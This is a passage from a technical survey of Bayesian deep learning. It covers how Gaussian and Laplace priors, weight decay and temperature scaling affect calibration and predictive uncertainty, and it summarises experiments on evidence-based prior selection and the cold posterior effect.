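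N(1 − p) = w under the Gaussian prior, and

N(1 − p) = 1.41 under the Laplace prior.

With 10 examples, the Gaussian prior gives w = 1.63 and a confidence of 0.84, and the Laplace prior gives 1.80 and 0.86. With 100 examples, the Gaussian prior gives 3.36 and 0.97, and the Laplace prior gives 4.24 and 0.99. Confidence rises with N because each example adds to the upward pull on the weight while the prior stays the same. The Laplace prior gives higher confidence in these cases because its pull stays at 1.41 as the weight grows. With very little data, the Gaussian prior gives higher confidence. After two examples, its confidence is 0.66, while the Laplace estimate of the weight is still exactly zero, which gives a confidence of 0.5.

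The rise in confidence is reasonable in this example. If the true frequency of the label were 0.9, the probability of ten matching labels in a row would be 35%, but for a hundred it would be about 0.003%. A large network, however, can fit nearly all its training labels even when some are wrong, so a perfect fit to them is much weaker evidence that high confidence is justified.

The effect of data size also depends on keeping the prior fixed. If the training code fixes λ instead, the Gaussian condition is 1 − p = λw, which does not contain N. With λ = 0.1, the weight is 1.63 for any number of examples.

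The comparison between the two priors changes when several weights contribute to the score. Suppose the score is the sum of 100 weights, each with an input of 1. For a total score S, the Gaussian penalty is smallest when every weight equals S/100, and it is then 100 times smaller than for a single weight of size S. Under the Laplace prior, splitting the score across weights does not reduce the penalty. The table shows the total score at the MAP estimate, with the confidence in brackets.

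| Examples | Weights | Prior variance of each weight | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.63 (0.84) | 1.80 (0.86) |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 3.36 (0.97) | 4.24 (0.99) |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 7.23 (0.999) | 4.24 (0.99) |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 3.36 (0.97) | 1.80 (0.86) |

In the last row, the prior variance scales as 1/width. With 100 weights, the Laplace estimate is less confident than the Gaussian estimate at either variance. The shape of the prior alone therefore does not determine which penalty gives more confidence.

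### Experiments with weight decay

The best-known measurements come from Guo and colleagues (2017), who trained a 110-layer residual network with different amounts of weight decay, using data augmentation and batch normalisation as the only other regularisers. Too little or too much decay hurt accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) kept falling well beyond the decay that gave the best accuracy, then rose slightly at the strongest settings, which they thought might be due to difficulties in optimisation. They also found that ECE grew with depth and width. They did not claim to have shown that any of these relationships were causal.

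Calibration cannot keep improving as the penalty grows, because a strong enough penalty pushes all the scores towards zero. For logistic regression, *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) found overconfidence at small λ and under-confidence at large λ.

Joo and Chung (2020), in *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty*, ran a similar experiment and also tracked the size of the network's scores. Raising the decay rate from the common value of 0.0001 improved both the test likelihood and ECE up to a rate of 0.001, but higher rates hurt accuracy. At 0.003 and above, the decay overwhelmed the gradient of the loss and all the weights collapsed to zero. At 0.003, this took about 50 passes through the data. To find how large the scores should have been, they rescaled those of the network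 trained at 0.0001 to give the best test likelihood. No decay rate produced scores of that size, as they were much too large at rates up to 0.001 and zero at rates of 0.003 and above.

Joo and Chung therefore penalised the scores directly. For a 50-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, an l2 penalty on the scores reduced ECE from 13.95% to 5.52% and raised accuracy from 74.6% to 75.8%. Across their image experiments, penalties on the outputs often increased the size of the weights and never reduced it by more than 2%. Weight size is thus a poor guide to confidence in such networks, which fits the earlier point that normalisation layers cancel the scale of the weights before them.

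*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models from 16 families and found that several recent families were both accurate and well calibrated. This qualifies the 2017 finding that large, accurate networks are overconfident. Architecture affected calibration more than model size or the amount of pretraining data did. The paper compared trained models and did not report the effect of weight decay, so its results do not test the 2017 findings about weight decay.

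Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) tested this more directly in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*. They trained networks on photographs (CIFAR-10), molecular graphs (NCI1), a table of forest measurements (Covertype) and news articles (AG News). For each dataset, they chose the weight decay that gave the lowest NLL on held-out data. The table compares single networks trained with that weight decay and with none.

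| Dataset | Error, no decay | Error, tuned decay | ECE, no decay | ECE, tuned decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.08% | 4.91% | 0.058 | 0.012 |
| NCI1 | 19.02% | 20.10% | 0.143 | 0.042 |
| Covertype | 3.25% | 3.39% | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| AG News | 12.09% | 9.96% | 0.103 | 0.045 |

ECE fell by more than half on every dataset, while error fell on two and rose slightly on the other two. This agrees with the 2017 finding that accuracy and calibration respond differently to weight decay. Part of the improvement in ECE comes from the selection rule, since NLL penalises overconfidence and accuracy does not.

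Fredsgaard and Schmidt also tuned the decay for ensembles of four or eight networks. The ensemble's best value was lower than the single network's on three datasets and the same on AG News. Averaging reduces confidence wherever the members disagree, so each member can be somewhat overconfident without making the ensemble overconfident. On CIFAR-10, the best decay was 0.00075 for a single network and 0.00056 for the ensemble. Using the lower value raised the members' average ECE from 0.012 to 0.013 and reduced the ensemble's from 0.009 to 0.006. The gains were small and inconsistent. On Covertype, tuning for the ensemble lowered the ensemble's error but raised its ECE from 0.001 to 0.004.

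### Under-confidence in graph networks

Weight decay can also make calibration worse. Graph neural networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. Unlike most image classifiers, they tend to be under-confident.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer*, trace part of the problem to weight decay in the final layer, which turns the node's representation into class scores. Each training step multiplies that layer's weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. This has the same effect as dividing the scores by

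τ = 1/(1 − ηλ).

With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0005, τ is only 1.000005, but the effect builds up over many steps until the gradient of the loss balances it. Each class's weights then equal 1/λ times a sum over the training nodes, where nodes whose predicted probabilities are further from their labels count for more. The logistic example has the same form, with w = N(1 − p) when the prior variance is 1.

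Their remedy is to reduce the decay in the final layer only. On Cora, a citation network, this improved calibration much more than changing the decay in every layer, which also reduced accuracy. Across four citation networks and two types of graph network, with 20 labelled nodes per class, reducing only the final layer's decay gave an average relative reduction in ECE of 24.3% compared with rescaling the scores after training. These results are limited to graph data and small training sets, but they separate the effect of decay in the final layer from its effect in the others, which the earlier sweeps of weight decay did not. They also show that whether to raise or lower λ depends on whether the network is initially overconfident or under-confident.

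### Choosing the penalty for accuracy, loss or evidence

In a linear classifier with two classes and no bias, the predicted class depends only on the direction of the weight vector, while the confidence also depends on its length. The penalty changes both the direction and the length, but a λ chosen for accuracy is chosen only for its effect on the direction.

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, analysed the consequences exactly in a simplified network. Its first layer has fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the last layer, by logistic regression with an l2 penalty. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels come from a known noisy rule, so the true probability of each class can be calculated. As the numbers of examples, inputs and hidden units grow in fixed proportion, a small set of equations gives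 the error and the calibration.

Clarté and colleagues measured calibration by taking all inputs to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.75 and subtracting the average true probability from 0.75. A positive result means overconfidence, and 0.25 means that the confidence carries no information. They compared several ways of setting λ:

- With λ close to zero, the classifier was always overconfident. The gap reached 0.25 at the point where the network had just enough hidden units to fit all the training labels.
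- The λ with the lowest test error gave the most accurate classifier, but it was still consistently overconfident.
- The λ with the lowest test loss gave better calibration. The classifier went from overconfident to under-confident as the number of hidden units grew.
- The λ with the highest evidence gave calibration very close to perfect, but for a classifier that averages over the posterior, so this result does not describe a single network.

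The tuned classifiers had similar test errors, so a clear gain in calibration required only a modest loss of accuracy. The best single classifier came from choosing λ for the lowest error and then rescaling the scores, which reduced the calibration gap to about 0.1% without changing the error. Clarté and colleagues acknowledge that the two main limitations of the analysis are that the inputs are Gaussian and the first layer does not learn.

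*L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) bounds a smoothed version of the calibration error without assuming a particular distribution of the data. For two-class classifiers with an l2 penalty, it proves that this error on the training data is at most √(λ + e), where e is how far training stopped above the minimum of the objective. This bound shrinks as λ decreases, just as a smaller λ brings confidence closer to the perfect training accuracy in the logistic example. The bound for new data has another term, which grows as λ decreases because a weaker penalty allows more complex functions. An intermediate λ therefore gives the best guarantee. The proof assumes that the model can represent certain smooth corrections to its predictions. The paper works out the guarantees for kernel methods, which are linear in a fixed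 set of features, and not for deep networks.

### Little evidence on l1 penalties

Few studies measure how an l1 penalty on the weights affects calibration. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes the l2 penalty as effective, citing Guo and colleagues, and mentions l1 only in passing.

The closest experiments penalise the network's outputs. Joo and Chung compared l1 and l2 penalties on the scores of two image classifiers, with these results for ECE:

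| Network and dataset | No output penalty | l1 on scores | l2 on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.06% | 2.89% | 3.27% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 4.10% | 4.58% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 13.95% | 7.77% | 5.52% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 16.90% | 11.37% | 10.79% |

The l2 penalty gave the lower NLL in all four cases. It also gave the lower ECE on CIFAR-100, but the l1 penalty gave the lower ECE on CIFAR-10. In image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, *Neighbor-Aware Calibration of Segmentation Networks with Penalty-Based Constraints* (2024) compared linear and quadratic penalties that pull each pixel's scores towards the classes of its neighbours. The linear penalty often gave better calibration, while the quadratic penalty more often gave better segmentation.

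Neither comparison provides much evidence about a Laplace prior on the weights. A penalty on the scores limits confidence directly, whereas an l1 penalty on the weights also removes connections and changes which functions the network can learn. The logistic example does not support a general prediction either, because how the two priors rank depends on the number of weights and the prior scale.

### Temperature scaling

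Temperature scaling corrects a network's confidence after training. It divides every score by one positive number T before the softmax:

p(y = k | x) = exp(z_k/T) / (exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)).

This T acts on the scores of one network. It differs from the posterior temperature, which sharpens or flattens a distribution over weights. At T = 2, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, compared with 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1. Changing T doesn't change the order of the classes, so the network's accuracy stays the same.

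The user fits T by minimising the NLL on labelled examples that the network did not train on. Fitting T on the training examples would make it too small, because the network gets nearly all of them right. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) instead proposes choosing T so that the average confidence equals the accuracy on the held-out examples.

Temperature scaling, which divides a network's scores by a single number, is often enough to correct its confidence. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, which applies a full linear transformation to the scores, raised the ECE to 25.49% because it overfitted the held-out data. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear scaling method that always preserves the predicted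 class.

Mattei and Loureiro also find that fitting T fails when the network classifies every held-out example correctly. The NLL then keeps falling as T approaches zero, and every confidence approaches 1. The scaled logits grow without bound, as the logits do in training without a penalty. A single mistake on the held-out examples is enough to make the best T unique and easy to find. The failure is most likely with a small held-out set, and requiring T to be at least 1 prevents the fit from raising confidence.

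Small held-out sets cause worse problems in ensembles, where rescaling the members before averaging can change the predicted class. Fredsgaard and Schmidt held out 1% of the NCI1 training data, about 33 graphs, and fitted a separate temperature T to each of four networks. The ensemble's error rose from 19% to 31%. With enough held-out data, the error was stable. On CIFAR-10, however, fitting each member separately still improved the members' calibration but worsened the ensemble's. Fitting one shared T to the ensemble's average prediction worked better.

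Temperature scaling takes much less computation than tuning a penalty, which requires training the network again for every value of λ. But no value of T can reduce the network's error, whereas weight decay reduced it from 8.08% to 4.91% on CIFAR-10. It is therefore sensible to choose the penalty mainly for accuracy and then use T to correct the remaining miscalibration. The exact analysis of the simplified network supports this, although Joo and Chung's penalties on the scores sometimes did better than temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, their l2 version had an ECE of 5.52%, against 8.41% for temperature scaling.

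### Calibrated confidence and doubt about the weights

Even perfect calibration does not show how well the data determine the weights. The earlier classifier has one weight, a Gaussian prior of variance 1 and inputs that are always 1. Training it on ten examples, all from class A, gives a MAP weight of 1.63. Training it on a thousand examples, 840 of them from class A, gives 1.65. Both trained networks predict class A with a confidence of 0.84.

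The two posteriors have very different widths. At the posterior's peak, the curvature of the negative log-posterior is Np(1 − p) + 1, and the Laplace approximation sets the standard deviation to one over the square root of that, which is 0.65 for ten examples and 0.09 for a thousand. The MAP prediction is 0.84 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether that confidence mostly reflects a lack of data, as it does with ten examples, or noise in the labels, as it does with a thousand.

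A stronger penalty would move each estimate towards zero but would still leave a single weight estimate. Temperature scaling would divide that weight by T. Since T is the same for every input, it can correct the average confidence but cannot identify the inputs for which plausible weight settings give different predictions.

The entropy-based measure of such disagreement is always zero for a single network, because it has only one prediction to average. Joo and Chung acknowledge this limitation of their method. The two networks above would make nearly identical predictions at any other input. At x = 5, both give class A a probability of 0.9997, although one was trained on ten examples and the other on a thousand.

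## How the prior sets the spread of predictions averaged over many weights

Predictions averaged over the posterior can reflect whether the model was trained on ten examples or a thousand, because they depend on the posterior's width as well as its peak. The prior helps set that width. In linear regression, the prior's effect has an exact formula, which also explains much of how the approximations used for neural networks behave.

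### The predictive variance in linear regression

Suppose a target equals w·x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance s². The posterior is then Gaussian with covariance matrix

S = (XᵀX/σ² + I/s²)⁻¹,

where each row of X is one training input. The variance of the prediction at a new input x, which Neal (2012), in *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining*, gives for a general linear model, is

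σ² + xᵀSx.

The first term is noise in the data and the second is doubt about the weights.

With a single weight, S is a number. If the noise variance is 1 and there is one observation, at x = 1, then S = 1/(1 + 1/s²). For a prediction at x = 3, a prior variance of 1 gives S = 0.5 and a predictive variance of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. A prior variance of 4 gives S = 0.8 and a predictive variance of 8.2. The table adds two cases, one with a hundred observations at x = 1 and one with a feature that was zero in every training example, so that the data carry no information about its weight.

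| Training data | Predictive variance at x = 3, s² = 1 | Predictive variance at x = 3, s² = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 observations at x = 1 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| One observation at x = 1 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| Feature never seen | 10 | 37 |

Quadrupling the prior variance makes no visible difference for a feature with a hundred observations, but it nearly quadruples the predictive variance for an unseen feature. With many weights, the prior's effect likewise depends on the direction in weight space. Along an eigenvector of XᵀX with eigenvalue e, the posterior variance is 1/(e/σ² + 1/s²), where σ² is the noise variance and s² is the prior variance. The prior therefore determines the spread where e/σ² is much smaller than 1/s² and has little effect where e/σ² is much larger.

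The targets do not appear in S. Under a Gaussian prior with fixed σ² and s², an observation of 10 therefore leaves the same uncertainty about the weight as an observation of 0.3, even though 10 is very surprising when the prior variance is 1.

### Under a Laplace prior, the spread depends on the targets

With a Laplace prior, the posterior is no longer Gaussian, and its width depends on the observed value. The next table again uses one observation at x = 1, noise variance 1 and prior variance 1.

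| Observed target | Predictive variance at x = 3, Gaussian prior | Predictive variance at x = 3, Laplace prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 10.0 |

The Laplace prior's sharp peak at zero narrows the posterior when the observation is small. When the observation is large, nearly all of the posterior lies where the logarithm of the Laplace density is a straight line. There the prior shifts the posterior towards zero without narrowing it, so the weight's posterior variance stays close to the noise variance of 1.

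If the weights come from the Laplace prior, their posterior variance under it is on average below the Gaussian's 0.5. Halving the observation gives an expected squared error of 0.5 under any prior with mean zero and variance 1. The posterior mean under the Laplace prior has a smaller expected squared error, which equals the average posterior variance. For a feature never seen in training, both priors give a predictive variance of 10, because the prior affects this variance only through its own variance, but the predictive distributions have different shapes.

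### The Laplace approximation

In a neural network, the Laplace approximation replaces XᵀX/σ² with the curvature of the negative log-likelihood at the trained weights. *Variation Due to Regularization Tractably Recovers Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) writes the inverse of the posterior covariance as the sum of the curvature from the data and the curvature from the prior. For a Gaussian prior, the prior's curvature is 1/s² in every direction. This prior precision sets the error bars wherever the likelihood is flat. In a direction with a data curvature of 100, raising s² from 1 to 4 leaves the posterior variance at 0.010. With a data curvature of 0.01, the same change raises the variance from 0.99 to 3.85.

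In classification, this variance pulls the predicted probability towards 0.5. If a two-class score has mean m and variance v under the approximate posterior, a standard approximation to the averaged probability is

1/(1 + exp(−m/√(1 + πv/8))).

Suppose m = 2 and the data carry no information about the weight direction that affects the output at this input, so v = s². Without averaging, the network's confidence is 0.88. Averaging lowers it to 0.84 when s² = 1 and to 0.78 when s² = 4.

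Because the prior precision directly affects the spread of predictions, people often change it after training. *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations* (2020) describes this as a form of uncertainty tuning, because it changes only the width of the Gaussian around the trained weights and leaves the weights themselves fixed. The tuned value may improve the predictions, but it is no longer the prior the network was trained with.

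The exact method needs a great deal of computation because the curvature matrix of a network with a million weights has 10^12 entries. Common versions keep only the diagonal, or approximate each layer's part by a product of two smaller matrices. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) introduced a software library for these versions and suggested that people had avoided the method partly because they assumed it needed a lot of computation and was hard to implement.

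The Laplace approximation is poorly suited to a Laplace prior. The second derivative of |w|/b is zero everywhere except at w = 0, where it does not exist, so the prior adds no curvature at a nonzero weight. With an observation of 2, the MAP estimate is 0.59 and the approximation gives the weight a variance of 1, while the exact posterior variance is 0.63. With an observation of 0.3, the MAP estimate is zero, where the curvature is undefined. The same happens to every weight that the l1 penalty sets to zero, including all those that the data do not inform, for which the prior matters most. The negative log-density of a Cauchy prior curves downwards beyond a certain distance from zero, so there the prior subtracts from the curvature that the data contribute.

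In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) therefore used this approximation only with priors for which their software could compute the curvature.

### Variational inference

Variational inference adjusts an approximate posterior q(w) to maximise

E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p),

where the first term is the average fit to the data and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q has moved from the prior p. Take one weight to which q gives mean m and variance r², with a Gaussian prior of variance s². Its share of the second term is

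½ (r²/s² + m²/s² − 1 − log(r²/s²)).

If the weight has no effect on the likelihood, the best choice is m = 0 and r = s, which minimizes this expression and makes the approximate posterior for that weight equal to its prior. This is correct for the unseen feature in the first table, and the approximation gives exactly 10 or 37.

The kink in the Laplace prior causes no difficulty here, because the divergence depends on the average of the log-prior over q, not on its curvature. But q is still a Gaussian, so it can't match the Laplace prior exactly. For a weight with no data and a Laplace prior of variance 1, the Gaussian that minimizes the divergence has a variance of π/4, or about 0.79. The predictive variance for the unseen feature at x = 3 is then 8.1 instead of 10.

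### When mean-field inference gives too much spread

In linear regression, mean-field inference, which treats the weights as independent, overestimates the variance of its predictions on inputs like the training data, despite its reputation for overconfidence. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) show this in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*.

Suppose a model has two inputs, both equal to 1 in all ten training examples, and the noise and prior variances are 1. The data determine the sum of the two weights well but carry no information about their difference. The exact posterior therefore has a strong negative correlation between the weights. The mean-field posterior cannot include a correlation, and it gives each weight a variance of 1/11.

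| New input | Weight part of the variance, exact | Weight part of the variance, mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), like the training data | 0.095 | 0.18 |
| (1, −1), unlike the training data | 2 | 0.18 |

The mean-field variance is 1.91 times the exact variance in the first direction and 0.09 times in the second. These ratios average 1, and Odgers and colleagues prove that this holds in general over the principal directions of the exact posterior. So if mean-field inference gives too little spread in many directions, it must give too much in others. Their main theorem is that, in linear regression with the same Gaussian prior on every weight, the mean-field predictive variance averaged over the training inputs is never below the exact one.

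The excess can become extreme when there are many weights. Suppose all 100 training inputs have length 1 and lie along the diagonal where every coordinate is equal. The exact posterior variance in that direction is 1/101, or about 0.01, whatever the number of weights P. The mean-field posterior divides the same information among P separate weights and gives each a variance of 1/(1 + 100/P), which is 0.02 for two weights and 0.91 for 1,024. In a simulation of this kind with 1,024 weights, Odgers and colleagues found that the mean-field predictions were almost indistinguishable from those of the prior, although the exact posterior fit the function well.

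This gives another reason why posteriors can predict better at temperatures below 1. In this model, a temperature T multiplies the mean-field covariance by T and leaves the mean unchanged. In the two-input example, T = 0.52 gives exactly the right variance at (1, 1) but nearly halves the variance at (1, −1), which was already far too small. On several real regression datasets, with 500 bell-shaped functions of the inputs as features, the temperature that best matched the exact posterior was below 1 for ordinary test points. For points unlike the training data, it was always higher and often above 1. The theory assumes a correct prior and noise model, so an improvement at low temperature in a mean-field experiment is not by itself evidence that the Gaussian prior is wrong.

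It is less certain how far this applies to neural networks. Odgers and colleagues trained two networks with two hidden layers each on a one-dimensional curve, one with 16 units per layer and the other with 512. The larger network had much wider error bars in the region with data, but they had no exact posterior to compare it with. They also cite a proof by Coker and colleagues (2022) of the same effect, in which the predictions of certain mean-field networks return to the prior as the networks get wider. The loss in trained networks is known to curve sharply in a few directions and to be nearly flat in the rest, and the linear theory predicts the largest errors for this shape.

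### Samplers and ensembles

A sampler such as HMC includes the prior's pull towards zero in every step. If a weight has no effect on the likelihood, this is the only pull on it, so its samples follow the prior, whatever the prior's shape. The sampler doesn't need to estimate curvature or fit a Gaussian.

In a deep ensemble, the prior has an almost opposite effect. An l2 penalty pulls the weight of an unseen feature to zero in every member, so that feature adds no variance to the ensemble's predictions. Without a penalty, each member keeps its random initial value for that weight, so the weight varies across members as much as it did at initialization. A wider prior therefore increases an ensemble's spread only to the extent that the weaker penalty lets its members differ. Repulsive ensembles correct this by adding a term that pushes the members apart, ideally spreading them over the posterior.

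Cheng and colleagues compared these families of methods on three sets of small images. They tested two mean-field methods, the Laplace approximation and four kinds of repulsive ensemble, at temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth, with up to four priors (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t). Within each method, the accuracy curves for the different priors nearly coincided, and the differences between methods were much larger. The mean-field methods were the weakest even at their best temperature. The Laplace approximation had good NLL but poor ECE, and the repulsive ensembles did well on most measures.

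This is good evidence about what a practitioner gains by changing only the prior family, but weaker evidence about the posteriors themselves, since a poor approximation can hide a real difference between two priors. Cheng and colleagues also kept the prior scales fixed and chose the training settings by accuracy, not by any measure of uncertainty. Sampling experiments such as those of Izmailov and colleagues test the posteriors more directly.

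### Choosing the scale by the evidence

All of these methods need a value for s². MacKay's answer was to choose the value that maximises the evidence. In linear regression, with m as the posterior mean of the weights, Neal writes the logarithm of the evidence in a form equivalent to

−½ log(|s²I|/|S|) − ‖y − Xm‖²/2σ² − ‖m‖²/2s² − (N/2) log(2πσ²).

The first term measures how far the posterior has contracted from the prior, and it counts against a wide prior. The second is the fit to the data. The third counts against a prior too narrow for the weights that the data require. Setting the derivative with respect to s² to zero gives

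s² = ‖m‖²/γ, with γ = Σ e_i/(e_i + σ²/s²),

where the e_i are the eigenvalues of XᵀX. Each term of γ is the factor by which ridge regression shrinks the solution in one direction. It is close to 1 if the data determine that direction and close to 0 if the prior does, so γ is the effective number of parameters. The matching update for the noise is σ² = ‖y − Xm‖²/(N − γ). Since γ and m depend on s² and σ², one starts from a guess and repeats the updates until the values settle.

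MacKay's example with four measured and four unmeasured quantities shows why ‖m‖² is divided by γ. The updates settle at s² = 8.04 and γ = 3.56. The unmeasured quantities add nothing to γ or ‖m‖², so they don't affect s². Dividing by eight, the total number of quantities, would reduce s² to 2.03. The 95% interval for an unmeasured quantity would then be ±2.8 instead of ±5.6, only because the analyst had included more quantities with no data.

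The method treats a single value of s² as certain. With one observation of 0.3 and noise variance 1, the pruning effect that Hansen and Rasmussen analysed sets s to zero. The predictive variance at x = 3 is then 1, all of it from noise, which one observation cannot justify. Neal calls the method semi-Bayesian because it fixes s² at one value. He also describes the fully Bayesian alternative, which gives s² its own prior and averages the predictions over the posterior of s² as well as that of the weights.

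Neural networks have no exact formula, so MacKay, in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, used the Laplace approximation, replacing XᵀX/σ² with the curvature of the loss at the trained weights. MacKay later listed the advantages over cross-validation. All the data can be used for training, the constants can change while the network trains, the objective lacks the noise of a validation score, and its gradient can be used to set many constants at once.

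### The evidence method in modern networks

In *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021) extended the method to larger networks with approximations to the curvature that take little compute. They gave each layer's Gaussian prior its own scale. In the image experiments, they paused weight training after every ten passes through the data and took 100 gradient steps on the prior scales to raise the estimated evidence. This took about twice as long as one ordinary run. They left out batch normalisation because it conflicts with a Gaussian prior.

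On CIFAR-10, the method raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 77.4% with a cross-validated prior to 80.2%, and lowered its NLL from 0.68 to 0.60. For a residual network, compared with settings from earlier work, it raised accuracy from 83.7% to 85.8% and lowered NLL from 1.06 to 0.46. It matched or beat cross-validation on six of eight small regression problems, but did far worse on one of the others, with an NLL of 5.89 against 1.01 for a cross-validated Laplace approximation. The regression results used a single trained network for prediction, and averaging over the posterior added little, so much of the benefit there came from a better penalty and hardly any from a better spread of predictions.

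Immer and colleagues also ranked about 40 architectures by their estimated evidence on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the rank correlation with test accuracy was 97% on both. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) uses the same kind of estimate to learn which changes to an input a network should ignore.

### Why high evidence need not mean good predictions

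Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, object that the evidence answers a different question. It measures how probable the training data are under the prior, whereas a user wants to know how well the posterior predicts new data. The two come apart because the evidence is a product of successive predictions:

p(D) = p(y_1) × p(y_2 | y_1) × p(y_3 | y_1, y_2) × …

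The early factors in the evidence, which the model predicts from almost no data, count as much as the late ones. A model with a broad prior can learn quickly but predict the first few examples so poorly that its evidence never catches up. Lotfi and colleagues generated data from a sum of sine and cosine waves of nine frequencies and compared a model with all nine to one with only three. The larger model predicted better after about 50 examples, but its evidence was lower than the smaller model's until there were 297.

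The same bias affects the choice of prior scale. If the best weights are large but some small weights fit moderately well, a narrow prior can have higher evidence than a wide one, because a prior wide enough to include the best weights also includes many weights that fit very poorly. The bias disappears with enough data.

In deep networks, the Laplace approximation adds another error because it measures the volume around only one peak of the posterior. Widening the prior may bring in other peaks that fit equally well, in which case the true evidence hardly changes. The estimate omits these peaks and falls, so it understates the evidence for wide priors.

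Lotfi and colleagues tested these points on 25 image architectures. On CIFAR-100, with the prior precision fixed at 100, the estimated evidence rose with test accuracy across architectures. At precisions of 0.1 and 0.001 the correlation was negative, although the precision itself had little effect on accuracy. When they optimised a separate precision for each layer, as Immer and colleagues had done, the correlation was positive again. With one precision for the whole network, it stayed negative among the plain convolutional networks. The two papers' results agree where they overlap, but the two groups disagree about how far to trust a method whose success depends on how many prior scales one optimises, since no rule gives the right number in advance.

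The conditional marginal likelihood is a partial remedy. It drops the early factors and scores the model only on later examples, after the model has learned from the first ones. It correlated positively with accuracy at both high and low prior precisions. Using it to tune many constants can still cause overfitting, because those constants are then fitted to the later examples.

Variational inference can also choose s² much as the evidence method does, by maximising its objective, which is a lower bound on the log-evidence. Odgers and colleagues cite Harvey and colleagues (2025), who found that the standard mean-field objective gives underconfident predictions when it is used to learn constants like s².

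Choosing a prior by maximising the evidence may also fail to improve averaged predictions. The log-evidence equals the average log-likelihood of single posterior draws on the training data, minus the divergence between posterior and prior. Suppose two groups of weight settings fit the training data equally well but disagree elsewhere. Averaging over both groups can improve predictions on new data and widen their spread where the groups disagree. But a prior that excludes one group can have the same evidence, so maximising the evidence does not favour the prior that includes both.

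## Gaussian against heavier-tailed priors in experiments

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) drew weights from the posteriors of two ordinary networks under a Gaussian prior with s = 1. The averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained in the usual way, but improved when they artificially sharpened the posterior. This improvement, called the cold posterior effect, led many researchers to suspect the standard Gaussian prior.

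### The cold posterior effect

The sharpening uses a posterior temperature T:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T).

Setting T = 1 gives the posterior from Bayes' rule. Lower temperatures concentrate the posterior, and as T approaches zero, all of its probability gathers at the MAP estimates. Suppose only two weight settings are possible, with posterior probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the first predicts that a photograph shows a cat with probability 0.9, while the second predicts 0.2. The posterior average is 0.62. At T = 0.1, the two settings have probabilities proportional to 0.6^10 and 0.4^10, so the first holds 98% of the total and the average rises to 0.89. Setting T = 0.1 is the same as using ten copies of every training example and raising the prior density to the tenth power.

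For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, accuracy and NLL were much better at temperatures below 0.1, and the gain persisted down to T = 0.0001. The second network classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative and did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. Several earlier papers had also used temperatures below 1, some by mistake. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian network that performed well at T = 1.

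If the data come from the assumed prior and likelihood, no other temperature gives a better expected NLL than T = 1. A consistent gain from lowering the temperature is therefore evidence of a fault in the sampling, the likelihood or the prior.

### Was the sampling accurate?

Wenzel and colleagues used stochastic-gradient sampling, which is biased, so they compared it with HMC on small networks. They generated the data from networks whose weights were drawn from the prior, which guarantees that a temperature of T = 1 is best on average. Both samplers did best at T = 1. On the real data, changing the batch size changed the amount of gradient noise, but the best temperature stayed below 1. They concluded that their sampler was accurate enough and that something else kept the best temperature below 1.

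This conclusion now looks doubtful for the film reviews. Izmailov and colleagues ran the same code with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy and an NLL of 0.35 at T = 1, whereas the original paper had reported 81% and 0.45. They then used HMC at six temperatures between 0.03 and 10, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy and NLL. On CIFAR-10, however, they reproduced the effect with the original code.

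### Curated labels

*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) attributes the cold posterior effect to the likelihood. The people who build image datasets filter and clean them, so the labels are more reliable than the standard likelihood assumes.

For example, suppose an image enters the dataset only if three people independently give it the same label. If a network gives the label "cat" a probability of 0.8, the probability that all three choose it is 0.8³, or 0.51. The image's log-likelihood should count three times, but the standard likelihood counts it once. Sharpening the likelihood with T = 1/3 would correct this. On this account, a cold posterior is closer to the right posterior than the one at T = 1, and the prior need not be wrong.

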